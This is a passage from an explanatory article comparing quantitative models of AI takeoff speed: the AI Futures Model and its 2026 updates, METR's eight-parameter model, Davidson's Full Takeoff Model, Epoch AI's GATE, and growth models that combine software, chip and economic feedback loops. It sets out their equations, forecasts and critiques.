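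Lifland also had other reasons for the adjustment, so it does not measure the effect of those loops alone. A company with a vast supply of AI labour could speed up takeoff without new hardware by moving into kinds of research that need less compute, and the model does not allow for this. He also expects the model's unknown mistakes to make it too fast on average, but he considers the arguments for a faster takeoff stronger. He chose the total by judgement rather than calculation, and did not publish how many points each reason was worth.

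Kokotajlo shifts his forecast the same way and for similar reasons. He also doubts the model's finding that later takeoffs tend to be slower. By the 2040s, for example, companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute, and the first AI able to automate research might use it inefficiently. If researchers then found more efficient methods, they could advance extremely fast on the chips they already had, leading to a software-only takeoff.

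The AI Futures Project says in its notes that the model gives too low a probability to takeoffs of under ten years, again because the model assumes AI has no effect on the supply of chips. So the group sees external compute growth as an improvement on fixed compute, but thinks it still makes the longer takeoffs too slow.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found some of its results fragile. One parameter, which sets whether AI's ability to complete long coding tasks grows faster than exponentially, could alone move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative model for METR has eight parameters and treats coding and research taste as one skill. It also takes compute as an outside input and ignores any effect of AI on the economy.

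Write L for the number of human researchers, f for the share of research tasks that AI can do, C for compute and S for software efficiency. Then

rate of software improvement = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

People work only on tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same staff can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task. The exponent α (alpha) sets how much extra labour helps, and ζ (zeta) sets how much extra compute helps. β has the same role as in the software equation. The automated share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases.

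More compute therefore speeds up research both by allowing more experiments and by producing AI that can automate more tasks. Kwa attributes only 12% to 35% of the combined exponent to labour and the rest to compute. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, multiplying compute by 2.6 each year nearly doubles research output each year, before AI automates anything further.

The median simulation passes 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. By 2035, most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher and software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions. AI never does all of the research, so human work remains a bottleneck, and software cannot grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do. These assumptions rule out an explosion of the kind in AI 2027, but ordinary chip growth and partial automation are still enough to transform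 research in the model.

This forecasts when AI research becomes automated, not how long takeoff lasts after that. Kwa notes that takeoff could go faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. The date is not very sensitive to the split between labour and compute, because both grow quickly, labour through automation and compute on the outside schedule. It depends much more on how fast ideas get harder to find and how readily more capable AI leads to more automation. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI companies deliberately slow down or progress stalls. Progress could stall, for instance, if growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and nobody finds new ways to use either.

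### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts through 2026 without changing how it treats compute. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update still used the compute and staff inputs from December 2025, although its co-author Brendan Halstead said in it that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had in December.

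In the December version, a software improvement took effect as soon as researchers found it. In the August update, the AI Futures Project simulates the leading model's training run, so some improvements take effect only after the company has trained a model that uses them. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A stock of chips that limits experiments also limits training, and the change lets the forecasters test what would happen if governments restricted compute for AI development.

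Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, and in August he again gave the automation of chip research, chip production and the economy as his main reason. In the AXRP interview, released that month but apparently recorded before the April update, he put his median time from automated coder to superintelligence at two years, which fits his adjusted figures from December. He put his 80th percentile at about ten years, so even after allowing for the feedback loops missing from the model, he saw a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than about a decade.

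Halstead forecasts the time from an automated coder to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He makes a blunter correction for faster chip production by capping each simulation at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped, with equal chances for all four options. He thinks that modelling the automation of hardware research properly would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. For a quarter of simulations, he also sets a minimum of six months, in case real research has steps that must happen in order and that the equations miss. Both limits are rough, but it is sensible to use hardware mostly to rule out slow takeoffs and delays within research mostly to rule out fast ones.

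By November, AI progress appeared to be faster than these forecasts had predicted. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI at the level of top experts before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The same evidence suggests that Kwa's date for near-complete automation is too late.

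If takeoff is that close, the slowdown in compute growth in the 2030s hardly affects it, and the speed at which taste improves matters even more. ronbodkin divides taste into two parts. The first is predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The second is judging whether a better score reflects real value, which is much harder to check. If the second improves a sixth as fast as the first, AI at the level of top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027, with the same compute schedule.

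METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration at Anthropic, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers growth in experiment compute a likely cause. If so, part of the speed-up came from extra chips, and the November forecasts attribute too much of it to the software loop. Tadepalli also points out that METR measured progress in automating AI research, which leaves open whether superhuman AI researchers could quickly build AI that is superhuman at everything else. They may first need data from other fields, which more experiments inside an AI company would not supply.

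## Takeoff driven by rising investment: Davidson's 2023 model

In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, unlike in the AI Futures Model, the supply of compute depends on how good AI has become. As AI becomes able to do more of the economy's work, spending on chips and research rises, which leads to better AI. Davidson released the model in 2023, two years before AI 2027 was published, and it was the first detailed case for including money and hardware in a takeoff forecast.

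According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines economists' models of automation with Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors framework. Bio Anchors uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute training human-level AI would take. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces an online version of the model whose inputs anyone can change.

In Davidson's model, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate all of them. Takeoff lasts about three years in the median simulation, and between ten months and twelve and a half years in the middle 80% of simulations.

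### The distance to cross

In Davidson's model, the length of takeoff depends on how much harder it is to build AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson expresses this difference as a ratio of effective compute. His best guess is that training the more capable AI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, 10,000 times as many as the 10^32 needed for the less capable one.

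The evidence for the size of this gap is weak and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Data on human brain size suggest a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, so a tenfold larger brain might add more than 100 points, and a comparable improvement in AI might take only 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

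AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, so it could automate the easiest fifth of the economy long before the rest. But automating part of a job is awkward when its tasks depend on each other, so AI may not do much of the economy's work until it can do nearly all of it. Davidson considers it plausible that AI able to do all the work would take anywhere from ten to 100 million times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do the easiest fifth.

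### One trip round the loop

At each step, the simulation uses the effective compute in the largest training run so far to calculate what share of tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks if there is enough compute to replace everyone who does them, and there nearly always is.

Automation speeds up research on both software and chips. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explains the effect with a simplified equation. If L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does, then

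research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

The value of f ranges from 0, when people do all the research, to 1, when AI does all of it. Between these extremes, AI adds f times the growth rate of C to the growth of research input. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year (about 2.7-fold) and human effort in software research grows at 25% a year, as Davidson expects, AI becomes the larger source of growth once it does more than a quarter of the tasks.

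The threshold for chip research is also about 25%. Human effort grows more slowly there, but the research also depends on laboratory equipment, which AI cannot replace. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%, because AI raises this spending only by making the whole economy grow faster, and half of the economy's output depends on machines and buildings. This economic loop is therefore the last of the three to become important. At the start of takeoff, rising human investment still matters more than automation.

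AI has a smaller effect in the full model than in this equation, because the tasks that AI can't do limit total output. If AI automated half of all economic tasks, for example, people could move to the other half and double the output there. Running a vast number of AI workers could then raise total output by at most another factor of four.

In the model, automation increases spending on chips by raising economic output. If it raises world economic growth from 3% to 7%, growth in chip spending also rises by four percentage points. Davidson considers this cautious, because if chips were scarce, more AI labour would probably go into making them. The model concentrates AI labour on software and chip research, but not on building chip factories.

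Better software, better chips and higher spending then multiply to give the size of the next training run, and the cycle repeats. The cycle speeds up sharply as full automation approaches. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time is about three years for both software efficiency and FLOP per dollar. Two years before, it is 1.2 years for both, and one year before, it is two to four months. World output doubles every 8.4 years five years before full automation, and every 0.7 years one year before. This growth is too fast because the model ignores the time firms need to put new AI to use.

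### The spending rule

In Davidson's model, investment grows at roughly its historical pace until governments and companies "wake up" to what AI could be worth, and then it grows faster until it reaches a ceiling. Davidson assumes they wake up when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year. The faster growth therefore begins before takeoff.

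| Quantity | Recent growth when Davidson wrote | Growth after waking up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | Doubling every 4 to 12 years | Doubling every 3 years | 10% of world output |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | Tenfold every 18 months (2012–2018) | Tenfold every 2 to 3 years | 10% |
| Spending on chip research | Doubling every 17 years | Doubling every 4 years | 1% or 3% of world output |
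| Spending on software research | Doubling every 3.5 years | Doubling every 3 years | A fixed share of world output |

(The full report and its summary give different ceilings for chip research.)

Davidson calls these growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The rate for world spending on chips is an average of three rough comparisons: the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. For chip research, Davidson looked at how fast Nvidia and ASML had expanded their research budgets, and at American defence and space research after the war. The ceilings matter less, since AI in the model usually reaches full automation before spending on chips gets to 10% of world output.

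The rule is written in dollars but describes quantities of chips. Davidson assumes that after waking up, buyers would pay for far more chips than factories could make, so production would limit how fast their purchases grow. When the report was written, nobody could have bought $100 billion worth of AI chips in a year, because Nvidia's data-centre sales were only about $10 billion. The model leaves out any rise in prices and counts only the additional chips. It therefore limits how fast money becomes hardware, but it uses a single growth rate and doesn't work out how factories, power supplies or data centres would expand.

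Higher spending on chip research also takes a long time to produce better chips. FLOP per dollar depends on all the chip research ever done, and a few years of higher spending add little to that total. If growth in yearly spending rose from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing by even 10% a year, and a three-year takeoff would be over by then. Davidson suspects that this estimate is too slow, because investors might suddenly double the research budget instead of raising it gradually, but also doubts that the field could use so much money well.

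### Speed from chips that already exist

The fastest way to enlarge a training run is to use chips that someone already owns or is about to buy. In 2022, the world's graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year of running non-stop, and the largest known training run had used about 2 × 10^24. Davidson caps a run at 10% of a year's output, which would allow, for instance, a run that used 30% of the world's compute for four months. Under that cap, the largest run could grow about a thousandfold without an increase in the world's stock of chips.

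In a simple version of the model without automation, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year while its share of the world's chips is rising, and about 2.5-fold a year once that share reaches its ceiling. If the gap were 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold, the world could cross it in two or three years even without AI doing any of the research. Davidson also imagines a quicker route, in which one company makes a deal for most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model 100 times as large as any before it.

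In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the report's lessons, Davidson gives a 25% chance to a takeoff of less than a year, and says that using a larger fraction of the world's chips plays a central role in such cases. That fraction can grow quickly because no one has to build a factory first. But training on that many chips at once is a hard engineering problem, and a factory that makes other kinds of chips can't easily switch to AI chips. Davidson thinks the fraction might grow a hundredfold in one year with enough effort, or only tenfold in four years.

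AI developers can only gain this speed once. If they use a large share of the world's chips before takeoff begins, they have less room to expand during it. Davidson expected the remaining room to shrink to between 10-fold and 100-fold by 2030, because spending on the largest training run was growing much faster than the supply of chips. Larger training runs today could therefore make a later takeoff slower. They could also bring takeoff forward by attracting investors' attention sooner, so Davidson doesn't recommend them as a way to slow it.

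In the AI 2027 scenario, most of the room to increase training compute is gone by the time of takeoff. The leading company has about 20% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027, so acquiring all the others would give it only five times as many. It could also move its own chips from other uses to training, but it could not increase its training compute a thousandfold.

### How much comes from automation and how much from investment

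Davidson builds up the estimate in stages in his summary for Open Philanthropy. The simple version, in which only human investment grows, takes about eight years to cross the 10,000-fold gap. The full model adds more delays, such as the time new chips take to become a large part of the world's stock, and takes 12 years without automation and five years with it. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the median result was three years. The simulations are faster partly because their typical gap is smaller, about 2,000-fold, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

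The full report compares takeoff with and without automation in five scenarios. The short, medium and long scenarios differ in how soon AI can do every cognitive task.

| Scenario | Years with automation | Years without automation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
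| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

Davidson sums up the effect as a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Timing takeoff by the share of research tasks that AI can automate, instead of the share of tasks across the economy, gives lower ratios, between 1.5 and 3.2.

These figures don't measure the effect of investment, because human spending rises by the same rule in both columns. Switching automation off removes only AI's contribution to software, chips and economic growth. Isolating the effect of investment would require leaving automation on and holding spending down. Subtracting automation's effect from the total wouldn't work either, because the two effects multiply. If people put twice as much into chip research and automation doubles what each unit of effort achieves, the total research input is four times as large.

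The simple version roughly shows how much hardware matters when AI does none of the work. At Davidson's rate of software progress, better algorithms alone would take about 30 years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. Using ten times the share of existing chips would cut this to about 22 years, and also making more and better chips would cut it to the eight years above. Hardware would probably matter less in a real takeoff, because AI would also be speeding up software research. Davidson gives a 65% chance that, after full automation, software would improve faster and faster for a while on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

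Davidson also varied each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The seven with the most influence on takeoff speed were, in order:

1. the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task
2. the size of the gap
3. how much research suffers when more people work in parallel
4. the return to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
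6. how much the remaining human tasks hold research back
7. how far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run

Neither the growth of spending nor the return to chip research is on the list. The return to chip research is probably missing because new spending takes a long time to have much effect. But the ranking doesn't show that takeoff would be just as fast without more money, because the test compared slower and faster growth in spending, and even the slower growth adds a lot of compute.

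The most influential input, the compute required for full automation, also affects takeoff speed partly through investment. If the requirement is lower, full automation arrives while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, which leaves more room to increase that share. The compute gap between partial and full automation is also smaller, since it can't exceed the gap between today's AI and full automation. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

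Rising investment also makes very slow takeoffs unlikely. AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while the world was spending only around $100 billion a year on chip research. Davidson argues that investors would not neglect such an opportunity for decades, and finds it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless full automation needs at least 10^38 operations. In his model, 99% of the simulations that reach full automation this century have a takeoff of 28 years or less. By contrast, the AI 2027 forecast, which has a fixed stock of chips, has a tail of takeoffs that run past 2100.

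### Spending that rises by assumption

The main objection to the model is that it doesn't represent decisions to invest. Astral Codex Ten describes the cycle as starting when exciting demonstrations persuade investors to put more money into AI, but the model includes neither the demonstrations nor the investors. Once AI passes the 6% threshold, spending grows at the chosen rate, whether or not the previous round of spending made a profit. Davidson concedes this and calls the treatment of investment before and after the threshold "hacky assumptions".

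As a result, the model can show what would follow if spending rose, but not whether it would rise. It can't represent a crash after a disappointing product, or a company that borrows heavily because it expects full automation in five years. It also can't be used to test Davidson's argument that very slow takeoffs are unlikely, since that argument depends on how investors would respond to AI's growing value. Epoch AI's later GATE model is meant to address this limitation by deriving investment from expected returns.

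Events since 2023 suggest that the wake-up threshold was too simple. In the model, physical compute in the largest training run grows a little over threefold a year just after wake-up. According to 80,000 Hours' figures, leading AI companies' compute has already been growing about that fast, while their revenue is a tiny fraction of $3 trillion. Perhaps AI can already do 6% of cognitive tasks but firms have been slow to use it. Or investors may have acted on what they expect AI to do later, in which case some of the growth that occurs in the model's run-up to takeoff came early.

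More money may also buy less progress than the rule implies. Davidson points out that new researchers can take years to reach the frontier, especially in chip design, and partly duplicate each other's work. Delays in putting AI to use would slow takeoff further. Davidson's own forecast allows for both such delays and a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The median stays at three years, but the chance of a takeoff longer than 20 years rises to 10%.

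According to the AI Futures Project, the model with Davidson's original settings predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040, but compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

This changes the date of full automation, and the AI Futures Project does not report a new length for takeoff. The date and the length can move in opposite directions in the model. For a given training requirement, a smaller gap shortens takeoff but delays full automation, because AI starts helping with research later. Faster growth in compute and algorithms should reduce the time needed to cross the gap, but if some of that growth came from using up the spare share of the world's chips, less of that share remains for takeoff.

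## Takeoff with investment set by expected returns: the GATE model

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, replaces Davidson's spending rule with an imaginary planner who chooses how much to invest in AI. The planner runs the whole world economy, knows in advance how automation will unfold, and weighs what people could consume now against what automation would let them consume later. Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, along with an online version whose inputs anyone can change.

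GATE covers all economically useful tasks, both physical and cognitive, and has no milestones such as a superhuman coder. Its closest equivalent to a takeoff is the period from 2025, when AI can do about 10% of tasks, to full automation, when AI can do all of them.

### How the planner decides

*GATE* (2025) builds on a standard economic model of saving. Each year, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips (including the factories and data centres they need), research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also splits the world's AI compute between training new models and running existing ones.

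The planner maximises the well-being that a typical household gets from consumption, added up over time. Future consumption counts for less because the planner discounts it by 5% a year and because an extra dollar is worth less to a richer household. With the default settings, if the household will be twice as rich when an investment pays off, each dollar invested has to return about $2.70, before the 5% discount, to be worth giving up today. So the prospect of great wealth from AI also gives the planner a reason to consume more now and invest less.

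### From investment to output

Investment in chips and research first raises effective compute, the product of physical compute and software efficiency. Software improvements apply to every chip, while better chip designs help only new chips. The stock of compute loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence. Research spending improves both software and chip designs, with diminishing returns and a ceiling on each. By default, the model caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level.

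Compute costs more when the planner buys it quickly. This adjustment cost represents shortages of factories, equipment and materials. If x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, then

average cost of new compute ÷ normal cost = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

The adjustment timescale a is two years by default, and χ (chi), which sets how steeply the cost rises, is 4. Adding a tenth of the existing compute stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price per chip, adding half costs 3.75 times, and adding as much as already exists costs ten times.

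Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on how long chip factories have taken to build. It chose the exponent by judgement, setting it higher than the 2 it uses for ordinary capital. In the equation, though, slow construction only raises the price. A planner who pays ten times the normal price gets the chips without waiting, whereas a real buyer may have to wait at any price. The adjustment cost also makes the same chips cheaper if the planner buys them gradually, so it pays to plan ahead.

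The compute used in training then determines which tasks AI can do:

share of tasks AI can do = 10% + 90% × log(T ÷ T₀) ÷ log(T₁ ÷ T₀)

T is the effective compute used in training, T₀ is about 10^30.5 operations and T₁ is 10^36.5. Below T₀, more training doesn't automate any new tasks. Between T₀ and T₁, each tenfold increase in T adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can automate. Using more compute to run the AI on each task can make up for a training run up to about 300 times too small, but the AI then costs more to run.

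Finally, labour and capital produce output:

output = A × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

Productivity, A, is constant. Labour combines human and AI work, and the number of AI workers on a task is the compute available for it divided by the compute one worker needs. As in Davidson's model, tasks that only people can do limit total labour. If unlimited AI workers did half of all tasks and all human workers moved to the other half, labour would increase only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 350-fold, and after full automation human labour would set no limit. The planner can reinvest part of the extra output in AI.

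### What happens when expected returns rise

Suppose the planner now expects full automation to need a tenth of the training compute it had previously thought necessary. Today's AI is no more useful, but buying chips today does more to bring the large gains from automation closer, so the planner cuts consumption and ordinary investment to spend more on chips and research. Buying chips faster makes them more expensive, and the planner stops increasing spending when another dollar of chips would do no more good than another dollar of consumption. The size of the first jump in investment depends on that balance and hardly at all on AI's current earnings.

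Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, reports simulations in which heavy investment in compute comes before AI produces much of value, with a substantial part of the money diverted from ordinary capital. Once larger training runs let AI do more tasks, output rises, and the same share of output buys more chips. Faster spending begins in the first year because the planner already knows that full automation is coming, whereas in Davidson's model it begins when AI passes a threshold.

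### The default results

GATE's default planner starts by investing about a fifth of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives a higher figure of $25 trillion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world was spending about $200 billion a year on compute at the start of 2025, so the planner invests around a hundred times as much.

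The world economy then grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It exceeds 30%, a common definition of explosive growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. In the launch post's projections, AI can do most tasks within two decades even under cautious assumptions about research. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the online version for a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), and Benzell said the default settings led to full automation in about 2035 or 2040.

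Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call its projection of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. Epoch AI presents the results as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It recommends using GATE for broad patterns, such as investment arriving before revenue, and treats the exact dates and sizes as unreliable.

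### Tests with more cautious investment

Potlogea and Ho tried to tame the model by adding three frictions.

- Research spending looks less worthwhile to the planner, since a company that makes a discovery captures only part of its value. They set this "research wedge" at 10.
- The planner is uncertain how far automation can go, and begins with a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
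- People whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

The research wedge on its own barely changed initial investment. This was a mild test, because returns in GATE's research equation diminish so steeply that cutting research spending by 90% slows progress in software or chips by only about 28%. The wedge also does not apply to spending on chips, although rivals can benefit from a training run if they copy the resulting model.

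Adding uncertainty had a larger effect, and the two changes together lowered initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three frictions, the economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

In the uncertainty test, however, automation always continues to 100% and the investment pays off, even though the planner fears that automation will stop at 30%. The test therefore shows how doubt reduces investment, but not what happens when investors spend trillions and automation then stalls.

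None of the June 2025 tests changed the adjustment costs, so the tests show little about how GATE's results depend on how fast money can be turned into chips. The paper suggests very high adjustment costs as a case that users could try, and it allows an exponent from 3 to 5 and a timescale from one to four years. Doubling the stock of compute in a year costs about 2.3 times the normal price per chip at the low end of both ranges and about 156 times at the high end. Epoch AI does not list adjustment costs among GATE's most important inputs, but it based that list on experience with the model, not on a systematic comparison.

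Benzell and Fradkin also narrowed the range of training compute over which automation happens. This delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028, because AI then has to get closer to the final requirement before it automates anything new. With the most pessimistic settings Benzell could enter, the economy still grew by 10% in 2030. Benzell objected that a model for planning scenarios should allow for a scenario in which takeoff doesn't happen.

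### The case for investing before AI pays

Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, much of that money would be spent on AI instead. Potlogea and Ho argue that it can make sense to invest enormous amounts to reach full automation sooner, even if AI brings in little revenue in the meantime. Achieving it a year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars, so an investment of several trillion does not need a high chance of success to be worthwhile.

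This argument does not depend on GATE's dates, and it explains why it can be rational to invest years before revenue arrives. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, contrary to the common view that AI investment is a bubble.

If $25 trillion is the right amount, it is odd that investors spend so much less. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons, including fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and a tendency to assume that life will carry on as normal. They also accept that investors may see something that GATE leaves out, and they do not know which explanation matters most. The gap counts against a model whose main advance is to derive investment from returns. GATE gives some support to the claim that investment should be higher, but very little to the claim that it should be a hundred times higher.

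### One planner instead of many companies

The $50 trillion is also a gain to the whole world. The planner counts all of it when deciding how much to invest, while a company would count only its own profit. If several companies sell AI that can do the same job, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the AI, and most of the gain goes to customers rather than investors.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, considers the single planner a reasonable starting point. Apart from the benefits of research that spill over to others, a market economy would reach the planner's result if its financial markets were sufficiently complete, meaning roughly that people could trade and insure against every future outcome. Real financial markets fall well short of this. An AI company cannot easily borrow against work that its products might do in 2040, and a lender may refuse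 even if the project would be good for the world. GATE has no separate companies, lenders or interest rates, so it cannot show whether anyone would finance the investment the planner chooses.

Competition could also push investment above the planner's level. Golub points out that companies may overspend in a race if they expect the winner to take most of the market. Companies also ignore some of the dangers their AI creates for everyone else, so it isn't obvious that markets invest too little in AI research. GATE also leaves out taxes and subsidies, which Golub recommends adding because they could greatly change the timing of automation.

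A race would also waste compute. The planner trains one model for the world, while Benzell notes that about five leading companies each train their own. Dividing training compute by five might delay automation by only about a year, because compute grows so fast in GATE. Fradkin guesses that companies' failure to capture the full value of their research matters more than racing, so real investment would be below the planner's level.

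Benzell mainly objects to GATE deriving the saving rate at all. The model derives it from the preferences of one imaginary household, but automation would move most of the world's income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a very different share of it. Governments can also change total saving by running deficits. Benzell would rather let users enter a saving rate and see the results. That would make the assumption easier to understand, but it would bring GATE closer to Davidson's spending rule.

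### Full automation and superintelligence

In GATE, training mainly serves to increase the share of tasks that AI can do. Once that share reaches 100%, the planner gains nothing from better AI, and training compute falls to zero. Real companies would probably keep training AI to do things that no human can. Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are likely to be poor both near full automation and after it. GATE therefore can't be used to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

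Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, thinks GATE improves on earlier models in how it treats the use of AI earnings to build chip factories. But Greenblatt considers it a fatal flaw that GATE in effect ignores AI that is faster or more skilled than people. Such AI might speed up research or find quicker ways to build factories. The model also sets aside no compute for research experiments. The 95th-percentile scenario on the website was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median takeoff.

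Greenblatt finds GATE too slow, while the economists Benzell and Fradkin find it absurdly fast. These criticisms are compatible because the economists doubt that the physical economy could reorganise within two years, while Greenblatt's criticism is about how quickly AI itself could improve.

GATE also rules out the kind of software feedback loop in AI 2027. It measures research input in dollars, so a larger AI workforce speeds up research only by raising the output available to pay for it. With the default settings, doubling the growth rate of software efficiency takes about 140 times as much research spending, and increasing it tenfold would take several hundred times the world's entire output. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that a software explosion would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year, and they regard such an explosion as impossible in GATE.

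Hardware is also essential in GATE because the model limits how much software and longer thinking time can contribute. Full automation needs about 60 billion times as much effective training compute as the largest run at the start of 2025. Longer thinking time can supply a factor of about 300 and software at most 10,000, so the world needs at least 20,000 times as much physical compute for training. Epoch AI calls the software ceiling highly speculative and considers values from 100 to a trillion plausible. If the ceiling were near the top of that range, better software could in principle supply the whole increase. GATE's need for vast investment in chips therefore depends partly on its assumptions about software, so it isn't independent evidence that a fast takeoff would need more hardware.

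## Growth models that combine software, hardware and economic loops

GATE has almost no software feedback loop, and AI 2027's forecast has no feedback from money or hardware. Economists have since built models that include all of these loops and add up their strengths. In such a model, AI progress can keep accelerating even if none of the software, hardware and economic loops could sustain the acceleration alone.

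The fullest of these models is in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. They divide the economy into four sectors: software research, chip research, all other research, and the production of goods and services. AI does some share of the tasks in each. They derive how large those shares must be for growth to become hyperbolic, which they call explosive. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, expresses the idea in dollars, with growth being explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

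### How the loops add up

If only the software loop operates and AI does all software research, each doubling of effective compute eventually leads to r_S more doublings, where r_S is the return to software research.

If AI does only a share f_S of the research tasks and people do the rest, doubling the number of AI researchers in the model raises research effort by only f_S of a doubling. For example, if AI does half the tasks, twice as many AI researchers raise research effort by about 41%, which is half a doubling. The software loop therefore returns f_S·r_S doublings for each doubling put in.

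Chip research works the same way. Better chip technology gives more computing power per dollar, so this loop returns f_H·r_H doublings.

The economic loop has two parts. In the first, AI does a share f_Y of the work of producing goods and services. More AI workers raise output, and if the world spends a constant share of its output on chips, it then buys more chips. At first, doubling the AI workforce raises output by 0.6·f_Y of a doubling, because labour receives about 60% of income and the rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. But a richer economy also builds more capital, and once capital has caught up, the gain reaches f_Y of a doubling.

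In the second part, AI does a share f_A of all other research, such as work on medicines or farming. This raises general productivity by f_A·r_A doublings. Again, extra output pays for extra machines, so output eventually rises more than productivity does. It rises by f_A·r_A/(1−α) doublings, where α is capital's share of income.

Growth becomes hyperbolic when one doubling of effective compute leads to more than one further doubling through all these routes together:

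f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

Davidson and colleagues take the returns from earlier studies of research productivity. They set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labour's share of income (1−α) at 0.6.

| Sector | Return to research | Weight in the sum | Share of tasks AI must do to reach 1 without help from other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 100% |
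| Chip research | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.32 | 0.53 | Cannot reach 1 |
| Goods and services | – | 1 | 100% |
| All four, automated equally | – | 7.5 | 13% |

The evidence for a high return to chip research comes from the industry's history. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Investment therefore doubled about four times and computing power twenty times, so each doubling of investment came with nearly five doublings of computing power. In the rest of the economy, doubling research raises productivity by only about a quarter.

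A task that AI takes over in chip research therefore counts for as much as five in software research or in production. (The four authors' summary article puts chip research at about ten times ordinary production. That ratio is closer to the one between chip research and other research.)

The table also shows that AI able to produce all goods and services could bring growth to the threshold without doing any research. Such an economy would grow fast but steadily, because machines would build more machines. In a review of the economics of AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, but that automating research alone might not.

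### Automating software, and a little of everything else

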